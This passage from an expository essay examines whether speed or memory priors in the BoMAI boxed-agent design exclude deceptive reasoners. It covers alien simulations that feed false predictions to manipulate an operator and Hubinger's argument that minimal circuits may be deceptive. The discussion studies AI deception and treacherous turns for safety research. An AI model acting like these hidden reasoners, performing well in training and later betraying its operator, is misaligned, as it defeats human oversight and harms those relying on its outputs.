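| 24 | 400, 1,600 |

Larger tasks generally have wider networks, but this is weak evidence for the assumption because programmers chose the widths and nobody checked whether smaller networks would have worked as well. The two largest tasks have the same number of variables, yet one network is four times as wide as the other. Many of the networks aren't world models, because they choose actions or estimate rewards without predicting the environment.

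Cohen and colleagues present the results mainly to show that the assumption can be tested. They suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would be closer to comparing a room with the same room plus the outside world. Even that test would cover only the models that programmers built, while the assumption concerns every possible model that is accurate on-policy.

### Whether pruning returns

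A memory limit can prune branches just as a time cap does.

Suppose every conversation that BoMAI or its mentor has had fits into 10,000 cells, but a discussion of a complicated puzzle would need 10,200. At β = 0.999, a machine with 10,000 cells has 1.22 times the weight of the same machine with 10,200. At β = 2^(−1007), it has more than 2^200,000 times the weight. A very small β strengthens the guarantee in Theorem 5, but it also makes BoMAI more likely to use a model with too little memory for conversations more demanding than those it has already had to model.

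The memory penalty prunes different branches than a time penalty does. It can keep a conversation that requires a long calculation if the model reuses the same memory cells, but it may prune a short conversation if the model has to store many things at once.

Pruned branches can also differ in their output. If a machine stops reading actions altogether, the paper's definition assigns a special empty observation and zero reward from then on. The operator can't produce this observation, even by opening the door, so a single visit to the branch would refute the model. But a machine that runs out of tape may keep running and output anything.

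If the world model is wrong about a branch but predicts a high reward for it, BoMAI will try the branch and discover the mistake. If the model predicts a low reward, BoMAI avoids the branch, and the error can last as long as the mentor avoids it too. The lasting errors therefore affect BoMAI's choices much as null outputs would, even though the model may produce quite different text.

These errors are consistent with the guarantee that BoMAI will eventually earn at least as much reward as its mentor. But Cohen and colleagues also expect BoMAI to do far better than any human, for example by proposing groundbreaking research. That would require answers that no mentor would think of, and a tight memory limit can lead BoMAI to judge some of the best ones worthless.

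## Programs that reason about what to skip

A rule that prunes the right-hand door takes only about 20 bits because the agent's habit is simple. But BoMAI's answers may depend on everything the operator has typed so far, and a rule that prunes only the answers BoMAI won't give has to reproduce its choices. Listing 10,000 choices at one bit each takes 10,000 bits. A program that works out what the agent will do has a fixed length, so a 3,000-bit program would be shorter than the list once there are more than 3,000 choices.

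An agent that plans with the model takes the action with the highest predicted reward, so the program can determine the agent's choice without having to predict it. Rohin Shah's model does this by promoting one answer. A reasoner inside the program could promote an answer that serves the reasoner's own goals. Christiano described such reasoners in 2016, in an argument about the universal prior, M, which ignores running time.

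### Reasoners inside the universal prior

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano imagines people who record a camera's output, use M to predict the next bits and base important decisions on the predictions. He argues that some of the shortest programs that fit the record contain intelligent beings who predict it on purpose.

An honest program simulates our physics and then locates the camera. By Hutter's figures, locating one person takes 111 bits, and a particular sensor would take more. A rival program simulates a different and much simpler universe. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four states can run universes where life evolves. Beings with goals eventually control most of such a universe, and the program reads its output from one place in it, such as a single cell checked at regular intervals.

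If the inhabitants discover that their physics is very simple, they may suspect that someone is using M and that their universe contributes to it. They work out where a short program would read its output and write their best predictions of the camera's bits there. As long as these predictions are correct, the program keeps its weight while competing programs lose theirs. When a decision matters to the inhabitants, they write a false prediction. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's summary of the argument, concludes that many programs contain agents with preferences and that these agents will try to influence the prior and succeed.

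The inhabitants have one advantage over the honest program, which is that they care only about data that somebody uses for an important decision and can ignore everything else in our universe. Christiano finds it plausible that such inhabitants have a combined weight of more than one in a billion, which is a penalty of less than 30 bits. Dividing their efforts equally among a trillion datasets would add 40 bits. The total of 70 is less than the 111 bits for Hutter's address alone. The trillion is invented, though, and a much larger number of datasets would reverse the result.

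Cohen doubts that the inhabitants could carry out this plan. In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, he points out that they can't see the output tape. If their machine has 80 output instructions with three options each, they face 3^80 equally likely possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and intelligence doesn't help them guess.

Christiano replied that reading the camera on Earth also takes a complicated output rule. The inhabitants can send signals through many channels at once and ignore the output rules that nobody could control. They also needn't be certain to try, because a civilization that tries with 1 per cent probability loses only 7 bits. Christiano's reply seems stronger because the weights depend on which source is easier to read, and the inhabitants can design their signal to be easy to read. But neither he nor Cohen calculates how many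 bits either output rule would take.

### Why a time penalty might remove them

Simulating a universe until life evolves takes an enormous number of steps, and deceiving someone takes extra steps too. *Deception?* calls a program deceptive if it performs well during training in order to pursue its own objectives later. Such a program has to plan the deception, so a preference for fast programs may help to exclude it.

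Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. He suggested that BoMAI's highest-weight model might contain an alien superintelligence that predicts the operator well and eventually makes BoMAI display a text that manipulates him. Cohen answered by comparing two programs:

- Program A runs a fast algorithm that predicts the operator.
- Program B simulates aliens who decide to run the same algorithm. It then runs the algorithm and also works out when to start deceiving the operator.

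B does everything that A does and more, so it must be slower.

How much this matters depends on the penalty, as with the memory model's extra steps. Cohen was 97 per cent confident that running an algorithm inside a simulated world takes at least twice as long, and 75 per cent confident that simulating life would slow a program down drastically. If A takes a million steps per episode and B takes twice as many, the geometric penalty with β = 0.999 adds 1,443 more bits to B than to A, while S_Kt adds only one more.

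Christiano thought that B might avoid the slowdown, because a program could let the aliens write code and then hand control of the machine to that code. Dai pointed out that some machines don't allow this. C, for example, has no built-in command that runs a piece of text as fast as ordinary C code. Each of Cohen's world models is a separate Turing machine with fixed instructions, so it would have to interpret the aliens' code, which takes several steps for each step of the code. The choice of machine therefore affects the comparison.

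#### What the inhabitants can know

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* gives another reason to think that a time penalty would stop the reasoners. Beings inside a program could influence M, but they couldn't study how people use it by simulating them, because no program can compute M. They could simulate people who use a computable substitute, but a practical substitute would be a speed prior. It would penalize slow programs, including the one that simulates the beings' own universe, so they couldn't influence that prior.

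The simulation would also run too slowly. The person who uses the prior runs many programs, including the one that contains the beings. To watch this person, the beings would have to simulate a computer that simulates their own universe, including its irrelevant galaxies. By the time their simulation reached the moment when the person reads a bit from their universe, that moment would be long past for them.

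One commenter disagreed, giving the example of ten experts advising a government. One expert can guess how officials decide whom to trust and exploit that without simulating the government or the other nine. Beings in a program could similarly use rough forecasts instead of a full simulation. The post says this is possible, but that forecasting which false prediction would serve the beings' goals is probably hard, since it requires predicting another world's distant future.

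The claim that the aliens can't influence a speed prior also depends on how the prior penalizes computation time. If evolving them takes 10^40 steps, S_Kt penalizes this by only 133 bits, so a sufficiently short program could still have a high weight.

### Writing out the shortcuts or working them out

Dai replied to Cohen that B can be much shorter than A. An algorithm that predicts a human quickly on an ordinary computer may take many bits to write down, and specifying a reasoner with a motive to invent it may take fewer. Dai compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. A complete list of the inventions it needs to reach another star would be very long, but a general reasoner that wants to get there may be much shorter because it can find the inventions itself. Cohen awarded Dai $120 for this argument, the largest of his prizes.

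In Christiano's argument, the laws of physics take n bits to specify and a fast approximation of them takes N bits, far more than n. A program that contains the approximation needs N bits, but one that contains reasoners who know the laws may need little more than n, because the reasoners can work out the approximation.

Cohen first objected that this comparison was unfair, because the reasoners look better only because they have learned from data, and a speed prior improves in the same way once it has learned from the same data. Christiano answered that the reasoners also improve their predictions without new data, by thinking about which shortcuts would preserve the behaviour of the physics they already know.

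Cohen then argued that the program doesn't need aliens to find the approximation. Given a world model that needs 2^1,000,000 steps per episode, the phrase "the best approximation within a million steps" completely describes a faster program. A short search program could find it by testing every candidate.

Christiano replied that testing every candidate takes so long that a speed prior would give an exhaustive search almost no weight. He argued that the search has to be clever, and that a reasoner with goals is one way to achieve this. He asked Cohen for a concrete search method that is either faster or simpler than each such reasoner. Cohen didn't have a complete algorithm, but he noted that the most powerful algorithms people use have short descriptions. He expected the same of a good heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to decide what to try next.

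The table below compares these options using invented lengths and running times. In this example, the search tests about 2^100,000 candidates for a million steps each. The last three columns show how many times each prior halves a program's weight, so the program with the lowest number in a column has the most weight under that prior.

| Program | Length | Steps | S_Kt | S | Geometric, β = 0.999 |
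|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the approximation written out | 100,000 bits | 10^6 | 100,020 | 200,020 | 101,443 |
| Search through every candidate | 1,500 bits | about 2^100,020 | 101,520 | 103,020 | more than 2^100,000 |
| B, with evolved aliens | 2,000 bits | 10^40 | 2,133 | 4,133 | about 10^37 |

A has by far the most weight under the geometric penalty, as Cohen expected, but B has the most under S_Kt and S. Christiano is also right that the plain search has almost no weight under the geometric penalty. Under S_Kt, it has nearly as much weight as A, because testing all programs of N bits takes about 2^N steps, which adds a penalty of only N bits. Under S, it has much more weight than A, because S penalizes length twice.

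Confirming Cohen's view under S_Kt or S would require finding a fourth program. A 1,900-bit search without goals that took 10^40 steps would have 2^100 times the weight of B under S_Kt. Cohen argued that such a program must exist because "do science" is shorter than "do science and then betray the user". That would follow if the betrayal were an added instruction. But in Dai's example, the robot invents what it needs because it wants to reach another star, and many other goals would lead it to do the same. A reasoner might similarly predict well because it wants influence later, so its program wouldn't need a separate instruction for the betrayal.

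Christiano later noted that he had misunderstood a detail of Cohen's prior, and that part of this exchange depended on it. Cohen guessed which detail he meant and didn't think it made a difference. Neither had a proof about the shortest search method, so the dispute depends on their intuitions about what it looks like.

### Why exact physics needs a mild penalty

The geometric penalty excludes B easily in the table, but Dai argued that BoMAI couldn't use such a steep penalty and still learn the true model in a reasonable time. With known methods, an ordinary computer needs exponentially many steps to simulate quantum physics exactly. For 300 particles with two possible states each, it has to keep track of 2^300 amplitudes, or about 2 × 10^90. (Schmidhuber would deny that our universe needs so much computation.)

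Suppose BoMAI's observations favour the exact model over cruder ones by a million bits. If the exact model needs 2^300 steps per episode, the evidence can outweigh the penalty only if the penalty is at most 5 × 10^(−85) bits per step. At that rate, the total penalty for program B's 10^40 steps is negligible, and B's shorter length gives it more weight than A. A room with an operator in it contains far more than 300 particles, so the penalty per step would have to be even smaller.

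Under S_Kt, simulating 300 particles exactly adds a penalty of only about 300 bits, so the exact model could do well in a world that small. The penalty grows by about one bit per particle, so it would still be prohibitive for a whole room.

Cohen replied that BoMAI might not need the exact model. He suggested treating the best predictions that k steps can produce as if they were the true probabilities. He expected his safety theorem to hold with this substitution if the prior excluded every model that takes longer than k steps. BoMAI would then become safe much sooner, though it would be less capable. Cohen called this argument "shady", but said that if it failed for a safe value of β, BoMAI would be useless rather than dangerous.

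Dai was not convinced, because for any β above zero, BoMAI's models keep getting more accurate as evidence accumulates. BoMAI would therefore use many approximations over time, and Dai saw no reason to assume they would all lack a reasoner. Cohen answered that his proof chooses a single β that works for all models at once. But the proof relied on an assumption about the prior to exclude programs like B, and Cohen conceded during the discussion that this assumption might hold only if β is small enough.

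#### A penalty between the extremes

If BoMAI doesn't need exact physics, a moderate penalty might exclude evolved aliens without pruning many branches. At 10^(−20) bits per step, the penalty for the 10^40 steps of B is 10^20 bits. For a branch that takes a trillion steps to simulate, it is only 10^(−8) bits, so this penalty would do very little to prune the branch.

Dai expected a different kind of reasoner to win under such a penalty, one whose code is written directly into the program instead of evolving in a simulation. Suppose such a program is 20,000 bits long and runs for 10^15 steps per episode. It is 80,000 bits shorter than A, so A has more weight only if the penalty exceeds about 8 × 10^(−11) bits per step. At that rate, a branch that takes a trillion steps to simulate adds 80 bits to the penalty, so the prior strongly favours a cap that prunes it. In this example, a penalty steep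 enough to exclude the reasoner also leads to more pruning.

Cohen described the possible programs as a sliding scale. At one end, a program that simulates aliens evolving needs little code but a great deal of time, and each change that saves time makes the program longer. The program at the other end contains only A and the code for the betrayal, and is both longer and slower than A. Cohen thought he had shown that neither end was a problem, and he asked Dai for a specific program in the middle that was. Nobody in the discussion proved whether such a program exists.

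#### The memory version

The published version of BoMAI penalizes memory instead of time, which removes part of Dai's objection. A computer can calculate quantum probabilities by adding up the possible courses of events one at a time, reusing the same memory. This takes exponential time but needs little memory, so the true model no longer requires an extremely mild penalty.

However, the new prior doesn't penalize reasoners for computing between episodes. Simulated aliens could work out the approximation on the unlimited tape and copy it to the limited one before the next episode starts. Program A contains its 100,000-bit approximation in its fixed instructions, but B would need about 100,000 extra memory cells to hold it. At β = 0.999, the penalty for these cells is equivalent to only 144 bits of program length, while B is 98,000 bits shorter than A. If each bit of a machine's description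 halves its weight, A outweighs B only if β is below about one half. Cohen and colleagues let β approach zero in their theorem, so this example doesn't contradict it, but it shows that a mild memory penalty wouldn't exclude such reasoners.

### Minimal circuits

Christiano thought that the only good arguments for excluding reasoners apply when a prior ignores program length and penalizes only computation. A penalty on circuit size comes close to this. Reasoners can't save N bits in a circuit by working out the approximation, because the circuit needs gates to derive it and more gates to apply it. A smaller circuit could have the approximation built in and need only the gates that apply it.

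In *Open question*, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit for a task can contain what he calls a "daemon", a reasoner that predicts well only while doing so serves its own goals. In the discussion, he defined a task by a distribution of inputs and a rule that scores each output between −1 and 1. A circuit solves the task if its average score is at least zero. He didn't expect to find a clean definition of a daemon or a proof that a particular circuit contains none.

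Some tasks require a program that reasons. Suppose a circuit plays a game against an opponent that simulates an agent, and the smallest circuit that plays well simulates the same agent. If the opponent knows that later games will differ from the ones used to select the circuit, the opponent can choose an agent that helps the circuit win the early games and makes it lose the later ones. Christiano accepted that he would need an assumption to exclude such tasks.

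#### Hubinger's reply

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that for at least some tasks, the fastest program is deceptive. He also gives a reason to hope that selecting strongly for speed might exclude deception, since a deceptive program has to keep checking whether its training is over, which takes time that an honest program saves.

He argues that the smallest circuit that solves a task may itself be a learning algorithm. Suppose a circuit receives the description of one of a million games and has to play it well. If each game needs its own set of 1,000 gates, storing all the strategies takes a billion gates. A circuit that works out a strategy from the description might need only ten million. If learning sometimes produces deceptive strategies, this circuit can produce them too, even though it is the smallest.

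One critic doubted that the fastest program would have to learn, arguing that it would be quicker to identify the game and then run a strategy written for it in advance. A defender of the argument replied that the smallest circuit wouldn't work this way, since it would have to contain all the stored strategies. The defender also disputed the objection as it applied to running time.

Hubinger's argument seems stronger for circuit size than for running time, because a program can look up a stored strategy in a few steps. It also assumes that the learning process inside the circuit can produce deceptive strategies. If that process also selected for small circuits, it might avoid deceptive strategies, and at least one commenter saw this as a reason not to give up on speed priors. Nobody has shown that selecting for small circuits would work at every level. Even if the smallest circuit contains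 a deceptive strategy, the search for small circuits may not have caused the deception.

#### Combining speed with simplicity

Another drawback of penalizing only running time is that the fastest program that fits a record may contain a copy of it followed by arbitrary output, so its predictions are worthless. A penalty on length avoids this by favouring programs that find a pattern in the data. But Christiano's argument about n and N bits then applies again, because a reasoner that works out an approximation can be shorter than the approximation.

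Hubinger set out arguments for and against speed priors in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) starts from these arguments and considers how to add a speed penalty to a neural network's loss function. It proposes maze games as a simple setting for studying deception.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* defends combining the two penalties. It distinguishes two ways training could produce a deceptive network. In the first, training favours a network with the simplest possible goal, which is unlikely to be the intended one, and the network hides this goal. The post argues that a well-tuned speed penalty can largely prevent this. In the second, the network acquires a goal early, comes to understand that it is in training, and then acts to protect the goal. The argument doesn't cover this case, where the outcome depends on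 the order in which the network learns things.

Hubinger once thought a penalty on circuit size might rule out deception, but he later wrote that it doesn't and that he expected more from experiments than from theory. A critic objected that none of these priors describes deep learning, because training a neural network only adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance. That objection doesn't apply to BoMAI, whose prior compares machines with different limits on time or memory.
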